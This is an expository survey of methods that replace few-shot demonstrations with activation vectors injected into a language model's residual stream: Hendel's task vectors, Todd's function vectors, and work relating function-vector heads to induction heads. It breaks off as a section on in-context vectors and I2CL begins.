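# Activation vectors as a substitute for few-shot prompting: task vectors, function vectors, I2CL and their successors

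## What few-shot prompting computes, and what an added vector replaces

Few-shot prompting gets a language model to perform a task by placing a few worked examples in the prompt. The examples affect only what the model computes on that input and do not change its weights. Researchers also call this in-context learning (ICL). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) used that term when it presented the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3. The method is convenient because it requires no training, but the examples must accompany every query, and the model must either process them again each time or keep the results in memory.

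Since 2023, researchers have looked for ways to drop the examples from a few-shot prompt and keep their effect. They run the examples through the model once, save part of what the model computed as one or more vectors (lists of numbers), and later put those vectors back into the model's activations while it processes a query without examples. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (Woo, Shin and Hwang, 2026) calls these methods implicit in-context learning (implicit ICL). How well a stored vector can replace the examples depends on what the examples do inside the model.

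### One prompt, layer by layer

The usual illustration comes from the GPT-3 paper, and *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reprints it. Without its opening instruction it looks like this:

```
sea otter => loutre de mer
peppermint => menthe poivrée
plush girafe => girafe peluche
cheese =>
```

Each complete line is a demonstration and the last line is the query. Brown and colleagues used "few-shot" for prompts with as many demonstrations as GPT-3's input window would hold, typically 10 to 100, and "zero-shot" for prompts with a written instruction and no demonstrations. In work on activation vectors, "zero-shot" usually means the query alone, without even an instruction. Nothing in "cheese =>" indicates that the task is translation, or that the target language is French. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-J,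 an open model with six billion parameters, on six word-level tasks of this kind, including English to French. They kept only queries that the model answered correctly after ten demonstrations. Without the demonstrations, it answered 5.5% of them correctly.

GPT-3, GPT-J and most language models since are decoder-only transformers. Such a model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to the vector at every position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream; many papers say "hidden state" for its value after a given layer. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, write the update at layer $l$ and token position $t$ as

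$$r_l^t = r_{l-1}^t + a_l^t + m_l^t$$

Here $a_l^t$ is the output of the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and $m_l^t$ is the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time. The MLP runs after the model has added the attention output, so $m_l^t$ depends on $a_l^t$. In GPT-3 the stream is 12,288 numbers wide and runs through 96 layers. At the end, the model multiplies the last position's vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). In the example the last position is the arrow after "cheese", and the model has picked up the task if the first token of "fromage" gets the highest probability.

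A vector is a natural thing to inject because the final state, once the recursion is unrolled, is the original token vector plus everything the layers added. A vector injected at layer 10 enters this sum just as a head's output would, and the later layers have no separate channel that distinguishes the two. Every later head and MLP computes on the altered stream, so the injected vector's effect on the answer scores is not a constant shift.

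### How the demonstrations reach the query

An MLP works within a single position, so the French words can influence what happens at the last arrow only through attention. Each head multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to give every position a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. (The "query" here is the head's own, computed at each token, and has nothing to do with the user's query beyond the name.) *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) gives the head's output in compact form, leaving out normalisation and positional encoding. In slightly different notation:

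$$\text{head}(t) = W_O \sum_{j \le t} A_{t,j}\, v_j, \qquad A_{t,j} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

The softmax makes the weights $A_{t,j}$ positive and makes them sum to one, so the head takes a weighted average of the value vectors at position $t$ and before it, with more weight where the key matches the query vector. The matrix $W_O$ then maps this average back into the residual stream. Todd and colleagues found that in the ten GPT-J heads that mattered most to few-shot performance, attention from the last token fell mainly on the demonstrations' outputs, which are the French words in the example.

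One can split the average at the boundary between demonstrations and query. Let $\mu$ be the share of attention that falls on the demonstrations, $o_D$ the weighted average of the values there, and $o_Q$ the weighted average over the query's own tokens. Then the average with demonstrations is

$$o = (1-\mu)\,o_Q + \mu\,o_D$$

Without demonstrations, the head's output is $o_Q$, so the demonstrations contribute $\mu\,(o_D - o_Q)$. This is exact only in the first layer. In later layers, "cheese" has already attended to the demonstrations, which changes its own keys and values. An added vector has to replace this contribution, summed over heads and layers. Both $\mu$ and the two averages depend on $q_t$, and so on the word to translate, but a fixed vector adds the same term for "cheese" and "bread". This causes little error if the important heads attend to the demonstrations in much the same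 way whatever the query. Otherwise, one vector has to approximate contributions that differ between queries, which is the reason Woo and colleagues give for moving away from fixed vectors.

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove that, for a single attention head with the surrounding representations held fixed, shifting the representation of one existing token can give exactly the same head output as appending an extra prompt token. This requires a direction that changes the existing token's attention score without changing its value vector. They construct the shift for one particular state at the attending position. The match holds for other states only within a limited set, and their bound on the error grows linearly with distance from that set. More prompt tokens generally make the set smaller. Even three demonstrations contain a couple of dozen tokens, and a real model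 has hundreds of heads, so the theorem is better read as an explanation of where the approximation becomes less accurate than as a guarantee that it will work.

### The key-value cache

Each position attends only to itself and to earlier positions. The demonstrations come first, so their keys and values are the same whatever query follows. The software that runs the model can therefore compute them once and store them in a key-value (KV) cache.

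*PrefixBench-H100* (2026), a benchmark of serving speed, divides a model's work on a request into prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. It then decodes one token at a time, reading the entire cache at every step. Prefill accounts for most of the wait before the first output token when the prompt is long. *Building py-kvcache* (2026) describes prefill work as growing with the square of the prompt's length, since the model compares each token with all those before it.

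Every modern system uses the cache within a single answer. Prefix caching also keeps it for later requests that open with the same text, which *SwiftCache* (2026) treats as a separate kind of reuse. The inference server vLLM does this by hashing the prompt in blocks, of 16 tokens by default, and reusing any block it has already processed. This suits a fixed set of demonstrations well, because the three French pairs stay in the cache and only "cheese =>" needs prefill.

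Comparing vector methods with few-shot prompting that recomputes the demonstrations for every query overstates the vectors' advantage. When the demonstrations' keys and values are already cached, the vectors can still save the memory they occupy and the computation needed for every new token to attend to them.

### Reading a vector out and putting it back

Most of the methods follow one procedure. They run the model on the demonstrations and record its activations at chosen places, often at the last token, where the model is about to predict. They then average the recordings over several demonstrations or prompts, which tends to remove information specific to one example, such as "sea otter", and keep information about the task. Finally, they run the model on a new query without demonstrations and combine the average with its activations during that run. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion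 for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) compares this procedure with ordinary zero-shot and few-shot inference. Zero-shot inference ends in a hidden state $h_{\text{zs}}$ and few-shot inference in $h_{\text{icl}}$. In the paper's simplest formulation, the vector method adds the stored vector to $h_{\text{zs}}$ and uses the sum as an estimate of $h_{\text{icl}}$.

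Todd and colleagues first tried a very simple method. They averaged GPT-J's hidden state at the last token over a set of prompts demonstrating antonyms, then added the average at layer 12 while the model processed a single new word. The model produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. Across their six tasks, adding the average at layer 9 raised accuracy only from 5.5% to 9.5%. The hidden state does carry information about the task, but adding a raw average of it works poorly, and much of the later work improves the choice of what to record and where to add it.

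The methods extract different activations. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) takes the whole hidden state after one layer. Todd and colleagues' main method takes the outputs of a few attention heads, and Li and colleagues take the attention and MLP outputs separately at every layer.

Where to inject the vector is a separate choice, involving token positions as well as layers. Hendel and colleagues inject at a single position, the arrow after the query, while Li and colleagues inject at every token of the query. The evidence on whether one position is enough conflicts. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* reports that its single-position method kept some 80 to 90% of few-shot accuracy. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports that changing one position never transferred the task, although a classifier could identify the task from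 the activations with 100% accuracy. In the same paper, changing several positions together, about 30% of the way up the network, transferred the task 96% of the time. Hendel and colleagues used only tasks with one-token answers, which may explain part of the difference. Longer answers also require choosing whether to keep injecting at each generated token. Even without this, an early injection can affect later tokens, because they attend to the altered one.

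Methods also differ in whether they add the vector to the existing state or overwrite that state. Overwriting discards whatever the model had computed at that position up to that layer, so the token there could be anything, as Hendel and colleagues note. The model can still translate "cheese" because that word has its own position, which is left unchanged, and later layers can attend to it. Adding the vector shifts the existing state, so the method must also set the size of the shift.

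The last choice is whether the change is the same for every query. Most methods from 2023 and 2024 inject fixed vectors. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) describes a later group that makes the change depend on the input, for instance by training a small language model to generate a new vector for each query. Woo and colleagues instead fit a linear map from the model's current attention activations to the change that demonstrations would have caused.

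### Weight-space task vectors and steering vectors

The term "task vector" already referred to a difference in model weights. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tune a model on a task and subtract the original weights from the new ones, $\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$. Adding $\tau$ to a model's weights improves it at the task and subtracting $\tau$ makes it worse; they used subtraction to cut the share of toxic text from GPT-2 Large from 4.8% to 0.8%. Hendel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they borrowed the term, but they use it for a vector of activations. A weight-space vector requires training and has one entry for every weight, which at GPT-3's size means 175 billion numbers, against 12,288 for a residual-stream vector. Woo and colleagues' method has features of both, since they calculate their linear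 map from activations, without fine-tuning the model, and then fold it into the attention weights.

Steering vectors are harder to distinguish from vectors that replace few-shot examples, because both are often injected in the same way. Activation steering usually targets traits such as tone, safety or output format. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes the common method of taking the difference in activations between contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and adding it during generation. More robust versions average over many positive and negative examples. The user's prompt still supplies the task, and the vector changes how the model carries it out, by an adjustable amount.

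A vector that replaces demonstrations has to do more than a steering vector. If the whole prompt is "cheese =>", the vector alone has to determine that the answer is "fromage" and not "CHEESE" or "milk". There is also no obvious opposite to subtract, since translation into French has no counterpart to "Hate". Zhu and Zhu judge steering by how much of the trait appears and how much general ability survives, whereas a vector that replaces demonstrations has to produce correct answers. In-context vectors, a 2023 method, fall between the two. They come from differences between paired texts, but researchers also test them as a replacement for demonstrations.

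### Cost, accuracy and transfer

Whether a stored vector is a good substitute for the examples depends partly on how much it reduces memory use and latency compared with few-shot prompting with a cached prefix, and on how much work it takes to extract and tune the vector beforehand.

Judging a vector's accuracy requires both the zero-shot and few-shot scores, since a vector can at best be expected to close the gap between them. That gap varies a great deal. Li and colleagues measured averages of 58.1% zero-shot and 76.4% few-shot on nine text-classification tasks with Llama 2 7B, while GPT-3 improved only from 64.3% to 71.2% on the TriviaQA benchmark. A vector that scores 70% would close most of the gap in either case, but it would add 11.9 points on the classification tasks and only 5.7 on TriviaQA.

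A user can swap the demonstrations in a prompt to change the task, but a vector comes from one set of examples in one format and may not transfer to text that looks different. Early evidence suggested that it sometimes does. When Todd and colleagues added their English-French vector as GPT-J processed the unfinished sentence 'The word "daily" means', the model continued with "tous les jours" instead of "every day".

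## Task vectors and function vectors

In 2023, two research groups independently showed that activations saved from a few-shot run can make a language model perform a task with no demonstrations in the prompt. Hendel and colleagues saved a hidden state, which they called a task vector. Todd and colleagues summed the outputs of selected attention heads and called the result a function vector. Both are fixed vectors as wide as the residual stream (4,096 numbers in GPT-J).

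### Compressing the demonstrations into one state

Few-shot prompting might work in a way that no stored vector could reproduce. The model could, for example, look through the demonstrations for the input most similar to the query and adapt its answer, and for that it would need the demonstrations themselves. Hendel and colleagues proposed that it works more like ordinary machine learning, in which training turns a data set into parameters and a fixed formula applies those parameters to each new input. If $S$ stands for the demonstrations, $x$ for the query and $T$ for the model, the hypothesis is

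$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\,\theta(S))$$

The vector $\theta(S)$ depends only on the demonstrations $S$. The function $f$, the rest of the model's computation, uses $\theta$ and the query without using $S$ directly. In a prompt with examples like "Apple → Red", the first $L$ layers at the final arrow would compute $\theta$, and the remaining layers would apply it to the query.

An ordinary few-shot run need not respect this division. The early layers at the final arrow can attend to the query, so the state there may contain information about that particular query, and the late layers can still attend to the demonstrations. The procedure rules out both:

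1. The model processes the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →". The hidden state at the last arrow after layer $L$ is $\theta$. It cannot contain anything about the real query, which the model has not seen.
2. The model processes the real query alone, "Corn →". At layer $L$ the arrow's hidden state gives way to $\theta$, and the remaining layers run as usual. The answer should be "Yellow".

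Blocking attention to the query, instead of using a dummy query, worked poorly. The only free setting is the layer $L$, which Hendel and colleagues chose by measuring accuracy at different layers on held-out data. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in every model, although the LLaMA models tested have between 32 and 60 layers.

They ran the procedure on seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters (three LLaMA models, three Pythia models and GPT-J). The 18 tasks covered letters and lists, word translation, grammar and factual knowledge. The vector kept the 80 to 90% of few-shot accuracy mentioned earlier, while the query alone reached only 10 to 20%. For LLaMA 13B, averaging the per-task scores gives 15% for the query alone, 79% with the vector and 87% with the demonstrations. The individual tasks vary much more than this suggests:

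| Task | Model | Query alone | With task vector | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | LLaMA 13B | 31% | 100% | 94% |
| Present to past tense | LLaMA 13B | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| Last item of a list | LLaMA 13B | 7% | 70% | 92% |
| French to English | LLaMA 13B | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| Spanish to English | Pythia 2.8B | 8% | 76% | 82% |
| English to Spanish | Pythia 2.8B | 10% | 26% | 76% |

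On a few tasks, the vector does slightly better than the demonstrations. In Pythia 2.8B, it recovers almost all of the accuracy for Spanish to English translation but only about a third for English to Spanish. In LLaMA 7B, English to Spanish accuracy is 78% with the vector and 76% with demonstrations, so the weakness depends on the model as well as the task. Some of the high scores are also weak evidence of the vector's effect. LLaMA 30B picks the first item of a list 96% of the time without demonstrations, which leaves the vector little room to improve accuracy.

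These runs contain no demonstrations, so they show that the late layers can work from $\theta$ alone, but not whether they do so when they can also attend to demonstrations. To test this, Hendel and colleagues left the demonstrations of one task in the prompt and injected the vector of another. With past-tense demonstrations and a vector for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. With next-letter demonstrations and a vector for upper case, it produced upper case 77% of the time. With demonstrations of the last item of a list and a vector for the first, it produced the first item 78% of the time. The late layers evidently give the state at the arrow much more weight than the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that the lower scores may mean the demonstrations still have some influence.

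A stored vector would be of little use if it depended heavily on which demonstrations were in the prompt. "In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" tested this by extracting 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, each from different demonstrations and a different dummy query. Vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks, and a two-dimensional plot showed one cluster per task, with related tasks near each other. The paper also decoded the vectors into vocabulary tokens, as if each were the model's final hidden state. In LLaMA 13B, the top tokens for French to English included "English" and "translate", neither of which was in the prompt. In Pythia 12B, they were mostly common words such as "in", "and" and "the", although the vector worked there too. Whether the top tokens are related to the task is therefore not a reliable sign of whether a vector works.

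*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) extends the geometric result to 12 models from seven families. As the prompt gains demonstrations of a familiar task, such as English to French, the hidden state moves towards that task's vector. For task variants with an unnatural change to the input word or the answer, the hidden states stay nearly orthogonal to the space spanned by the familiar task vectors. The neat clusters may therefore exist only for tasks the model already knows from pretraining, in which case the demonstrations mainly select among those tasks.

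Hendel and colleagues thought that tasks more complex than those they studied might need more than one vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) later showed that, in a simplified setting, a single injected vector can express only rank-one mappings.

### Finding the heads that carry the task

Adding an averaged hidden state to GPT-J's zero-shot run raised accuracy only from 5.5% to 9.5%, possibly because a whole hidden state contains much besides the task. Todd and colleagues looked for the part that carries the task. They examined only attention heads, since information about the task can move from the demonstrations to the last token only through attention.

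To remove the task from the prompt while leaving the rest unchanged, they shuffled the outputs among the demonstrations, so that "hot" might come with "small" and "big" with "slow". The shuffled prompt keeps the same format and kinds of words, but the pairs no longer follow a rule. If pasting a head's normal output into this run makes the right answer more likely, that output must contain some of the information the shuffling destroyed.

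The first step is to average each head's output at the last token over a set $P_t$ of correct prompts for task $t$. For head $j$ in layer $\ell$,

$$\bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Next, the model processes a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ twice, once normally and once with that head's output replaced by the average. Let $f(\tilde p)[y]$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer $y$. The causal indirect effect of the head on this prompt is the difference

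$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j}\mid\tilde p) = f\big(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}\big)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

A head's average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean of these differences over each task's shuffled prompts, averaged across all tasks with equal weight.

An example with invented probabilities shows how one head's effect is measured on the antonym task. The head's output is first averaged over 100 prompts, each with ten correct antonym pairs. GPT-J then runs on a shuffled prompt ending in "fast" and gives "slow" a probability of 0.10. In a second run on the same prompt, the stored average replaces the head's output at the last token, everything after it runs as usual, and the probability of "slow" rises to 0.18. The head's effect on this prompt is 0.08. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues used 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks, so a head's AIE is the mean of 450 such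 differences. GPT-J's strongest head has an actual AIE of about 0.053. No single head restores the task, and in Llama 2 70B, which has more than ten times as many heads, the highest AIE is only 0.037.

A shuffled prompt is an imperfect control because it still shows the format and the kind of answer. A list of countries with the wrong capitals still indicates that the answer should be a city, and GPT-J answered 39.1% of queries correctly after shuffled demonstrations. The AIE therefore measures how much a head contributes to the relation between input and output. A head that carried only the format, or only the information that the answer is a city, could score close to zero even though the model also needs that information in a zero-shot run.

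Todd and colleagues then took the heads with the highest AIE, a set $\mathcal A$, and summed their average outputs for the task:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j}\in\mathcal A}\bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}$$

"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" sums the average outputs of ten attention heads in GPT-J, where more heads brought little improvement on most tasks, and of 100 heads in Llama 2 70B. It adds the resulting vector to the hidden state at the last token, about a third of the way up the network (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J). The heads come from different layers, but their sum is added at a single layer. Adding each head's average output at its own layer instead worked about equally well overall, though it did worse on English to French and better on the past tense.

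Ranking the heads takes the most computation. GPT-J has 448 heads, and testing each on 450 prompts takes about 200,000 runs of the model. The same ranking works for every task, so a new task needs only new averages. These averages come from 100 ten-shot prompts that the model answered correctly, drawn from data sets such as 197 country-capital pairs and 4,705 English-French pairs. This takes much more labelled data than the ten examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt.

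### How much the function vector recovers

The main test covered six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, country capitals, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. Todd and colleagues kept only the queries that the model answered correctly after ten demonstrations, so each score is the share of those queries that the model answers correctly when given the vector.

| Model | Shuffled demonstrations | With function vector | Query alone | With function vector |
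|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The zero-shot columns measure how well the vector replaces demonstrations. In GPT-J, the vector recovers far more than the averaged hidden state did, but the model still gets over 40% of the queries it could answer with demonstrations wrong. The higher scores after shuffled demonstrations suggest that the vector doesn't fully supply the format and type of answer. Shuffled prompts already provide these, so the vector has to add only the relation, which is what the AIE selected for. On 34 further tasks, the zero-shot score was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B.

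GPT-J's results also differed widely between tasks. In one set of runs the vector recovered 83.2% for capitals, 48.2% for antonyms and 19.7% for the past tense. It had little effect on synonyms, movie-review sentiment or naming an athlete's sport. Todd and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer, so these numbers give little evidence of whether a vector can sustain a long answer.

Todd and colleagues argue that a function vector does more than make certain words more likely, such as French words for a French task or city names for capitals. If finding an antonym amounted to adding a constant vector $v$ to a word's representation, then "big" plus $v$ would give "small", and "small" plus $v$ would give "big". Together these imply $2v = 0$, so no such vector exists, yet the antonym function vector works in both directions. The researchers also built substitute vectors that decoded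 to the same 100 top words as the originals. The antonym substitute scored 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original, although the substitute for capitals still scored 58.1%.

The same vector also has different effects on different queries. When the query was "South Africa", the capitals vector raised the log-probability of "Pret", the first piece of "Pretoria", by 4.7 and that of "Paris" by 1.0. For "Syria", the log-probability of "Damascus" increased most. The later layers must be combining the vector with the country's name. This fits the finding that injecting the vector in the last third of the network has almost no effect, since too few layers remain to combine them.

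*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests this dependence on later components in Gemma 2 2B, using abstract patterns such as repeating the first item after the second (ABA). A function vector from 29 heads raised zero-shot accuracy on ABA from 1% to 86%, while random vectors of the same length gave 0.5%. Switching off nine heads that read out the answer reduced accuracy with the function vector to 13%. A function vector can therefore specify a task, but the model must already have the components needed to perform it.

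### Adding and subtracting function vectors

If vectors stand for tasks, arithmetic on them might produce a vector for a task nobody has demonstrated. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists of words. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first item (Italy), another is to give its capital (Rome), and a third is to copy the last item (France). To get the capital of the last item (Paris), they computed

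$$v^{*}_{\text{last-capital}} = v_{\text{first-capital}} + v_{\text{last-copy}} - v_{\text{first-copy}}$$

They compared the result with a function vector extracted directly from demonstrations of the combined task and with ten-shot prompting, this time on all queries:

| Task on the last item | Model | Ten-shot | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | GPT-J | 32% | 15% | 60% |
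| Capital | Llama 2 13B | 86% | 73% | 37% |
| Capital | Llama 2 70B | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| English to French | GPT-J | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| English to French | Llama 2 70B | 84% | 13% | 17% |
| Past tense | GPT-J | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Past tense | Llama 2 70B | 98% | 93% | 94% |

In GPT-J, the composed vector beat the extracted one on seven of eight tasks and beat ten-shot prompting on three. For capitals, it nearly doubled the ten-shot score, probably because GPT-J is poor at working out the combined task from examples and better at each part. In Llama 2 13B, however, the composed vector for capitals was only half as accurate as the extracted one, and composition failed for translation in every model. The successes show that selecting a word and transforming it are partly separate inside the model, but composition is too erratic to use without testing each combination.

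### Replacing a state and adding selected heads

The two methods differ in what they save and how they put it back. Replacing a state with a task vector loses little information when the token at that position is only an arrow, and the new state already has a suitable size because it comes from a few-shot run. A function vector is added instead, so it can also go into a prompt that ends in a meaningful word, including other formats and running text, but the user has to set its size. Todd and colleagues added their vectors without scaling them, whereas *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* multiplied its vectors by 25 in Gemma 2 2B, the setting at which accuracy levelled off.

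In their search, Hendel and colleagues only need to compare accuracy across a few dozen layers, after which a single few-shot prompt yields a vector. Todd and colleagues need to rank the heads, choose how many to use, and choose an injection layer, which they mostly set by the one-third rule.

The papers do not establish which method is more accurate, because they used different word lists, prompt formats and scoring rules. On GPT-J, Hendel and colleagues' vector scored 72% on capitals, against 80% with demonstrations, and 76% on the past tense, against 96%. On these figures, it does better than the function vector on the past tense, where the function vector scored 19.7%, and about as well on capitals. It is also unclear why a whole hidden state works well as a replacement but poorly, at 9.5%, when added to the existing state. One plausible reason is that adding a whole state also adds everything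 else in it, including general features that the existing state already contains.

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) treats "task vector" and "function vector" as synonyms and examines what these vectors contain using sparse autoencoders. These are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few recurring directions, or features. When applied directly to a task vector, an autoencoder split it into more than ten features, most of them irrelevant. The researchers then optimised the mixture to keep the vector's effect with as few features as possible. In Gemma 1 2B, this removed about 70% of the features without weakening the effect.

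Some of the remaining features, which Kharlapenko and colleagues call task-execution features, could partly induce the task on their own. Within few-shot prompts, 90% of their activation fell on the arrows, the position from which Hendel and colleagues had taken their vectors. A separate group, task-detection features, activated earlier in the prompt, where a demonstration had just completed the task. Disabling the detection features also disabled the execution features. This begins to explain how the model forms the vector, a question Hendel and colleagues had left open: the detection features identify the task in the finished examples, and attention and MLP layers pass that information to the next arrow.

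### When small models form a task vector

The 2023 experiments used models that were already trained, so they could not show what makes a task vector appear. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic tasks. In the main one, each prompt has its own weight vector $w$, which defines the task. The model has to infer $w$ from examples that pair a six-number input $x$ with the output $y = w^\top x$. After training a three-layer model, they took the hidden state at one of the outputs and copied it into a prompt with a new input and no examples. The mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for guessing. With the examples in place, the error was somewhat lower than 0.25. The model had therefore formed a usable but noisy task vector, although it wasn't specifically trained to form one.

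A vector appeared only when each output directly followed its input and the prompt began with a placeholder token to receive the injected state. Yang and colleagues found no task encoding when a separator came between input and output, as in Hendel and colleagues' format. They suspect that pretrained language models summarise the task at a separator such as an arrow because they have learned its meaning from ordinary text, whereas the separator in synthetic data has no meaning.

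How distinct the vector was also depended on the model's depth and the number of examples in the prompt. Models with three to five layers formed the clearest vectors, while deeper models spread the task information over several layers. In a four-layer model with five-number inputs, the vector was most distinct after about four examples, around the point where further examples stopped reducing the error much. It became less distinct as the prompt grew longer. If large models behave the same way, extracting from a longer prompt will not always give a better vector.

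The eight-layer models learned the tasks from examples, yet vectors extracted from them performed close to chance. Of the models tested, they are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that few-shot learning works by compressing the examples into one state. A model can evidently be good at few-shot learning without storing the task in any single place it could be copied from.

Yang and colleagues then trained for the vector directly. To the usual loss on predictions made with examples, they added a loss on predictions made from the query and an injected state alone:

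$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[\ell\big(M(P_i),\,f(x_{i+1})\big) + \ell\big(M([z,x_{\text{test}}];\tau_i),\,f(x_{\text{test}})\big)\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the task's true function, $P_i$ is a prompt with $i$ examples and a new input, $z$ is the placeholder token, and $\tau_i$ is the state at the $i$-th example, taken from a layer fixed in advance. When that layer was in the middle of the network or later, predictions from the vector became almost as accurate as predictions from the examples, without making the latter less accurate. The models also performed better when the rule changed partway through a prompt. However, these are toy tasks, and the technique changes how a model is trained, so it doesn't help extract a vector from an existing model.

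### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Before function vectors, the leading explanation of in-context learning was the induction head, a simpler kind of attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. After "A B … A", it predicts "B". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that such heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, beyond literal copying. Translation is already hard to explain this way, since "fromage" appears nowhere in the demonstrations. Three of the ten GPT-J heads that Todd and colleagues selected also behaved like induction heads on random repeated text.

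*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Each head gets an induction score, based on its attention on repeated random tokens, and a function-vector score, the indirect effect described above. In seven models, the top 2% of heads by each score do not overlap, and in the other five the overlap is 5 to 15%. The scores are still correlated, with function-vector heads usually ranking around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

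Yin and Steinhardt tested which heads few-shot prompting needs by disabling them, replacing their outputs with an average over many tasks, and measuring ten-shot accuracy on 19 tasks. Disabling the top function-vector heads did more damage than disabling the top induction heads, but the comparison was unfair because some heads ranked high on both lists. They then repeated the test without disabling any head in the top 2% of the other list. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads now did about as little damage as disabling random ones, while disabling function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

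The disagreement with the 2022 work arises partly because that work defined in-context learning as the drop in prediction loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. When Yin and Steinhardt used this definition, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the larger models. Long texts contain repetition, which copying helps predict, but copying does little for a prompt that asks for a new translation. The induction score is therefore a poor substitute for the AIE ranking when extracting vectors, although it takes less compute.

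*Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) nevertheless reports that the outputs of induction heads work as task vectors. It analyzes only classification, where the correct label usually appears in the demonstrations and the model can copy it. This may explain the disagreement with Yin and Steinhardt, most of whose tasks require an answer that isn't in the demonstrations.

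Yin and Steinhardt also used saved checkpoints from seven Pythia models to follow the heads through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt favour the conjecture that induction helps the model learn a more effective mechanism, which then replaces induction in these heads. This does not explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. They also considered that such heads might perform both functions at once, but then heads with little induction behaviour should matter less, and the ablations showed that they matter a great deal.

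*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) gives a reason for caution about the idea that induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads. In three models of about a billion parameters, the set of induction heads changed substantially during training, and even dominant heads lost the induction pattern. A falling induction score is therefore common, and it suggests a conversion only when the head's function-vector score rises at the same time.

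Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the link by training a one-billion-parameter model without the loss on any token that an induction head could have predicted. This excluded 31.7% of tokens and left little training signal for copying. The model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than that of a normally trained model. On 34 tasks whose answers could not be copied, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model. When no demonstration shared the query's answer, it scored higher, at 22.1% against 15.1%. Function-vector heads still formed, and few-shot performance still depended on them. The experiment makes a strong dependence on induction unlikely, but it does not exclude a small contribution, because some weak induction heads remained and the main comparison rests on one training run per condition.

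The relative importance of induction heads and function-vector heads may also depend on how the model gets its depth. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile et al., 2026) studied models of up to three billion parameters that either duplicate blocks of layers during training or run the same block several times per pass. Disabling induction heads hurt few-shot performance more in these models than in a conventional one, although function-vector heads remained important. A function vector extracted from such a model might therefore leave out more of what the demonstrations contribute, but the study did not test extracted vectors.

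## In-context vectors and I2CL

Task vectors and function vectors enter the model at a single layer, which is a poor fit for models that spread a task over several layers, as the deeper ones trained by Yang and colleagues did. Two other methods modify every layer at every token of the query. In-context vectors (ICVs), which Sheng Liu, Haotian Ye, Lei Xing and James Zou introduced in 2023, push all the layers along one precomputed direction, scaled by a single number. I2CL, which Li and colleagues proposed in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, stores two vectors per layer and fits four numbers per layer to control how they mix with the model's own activations.

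### One direction from paired texts

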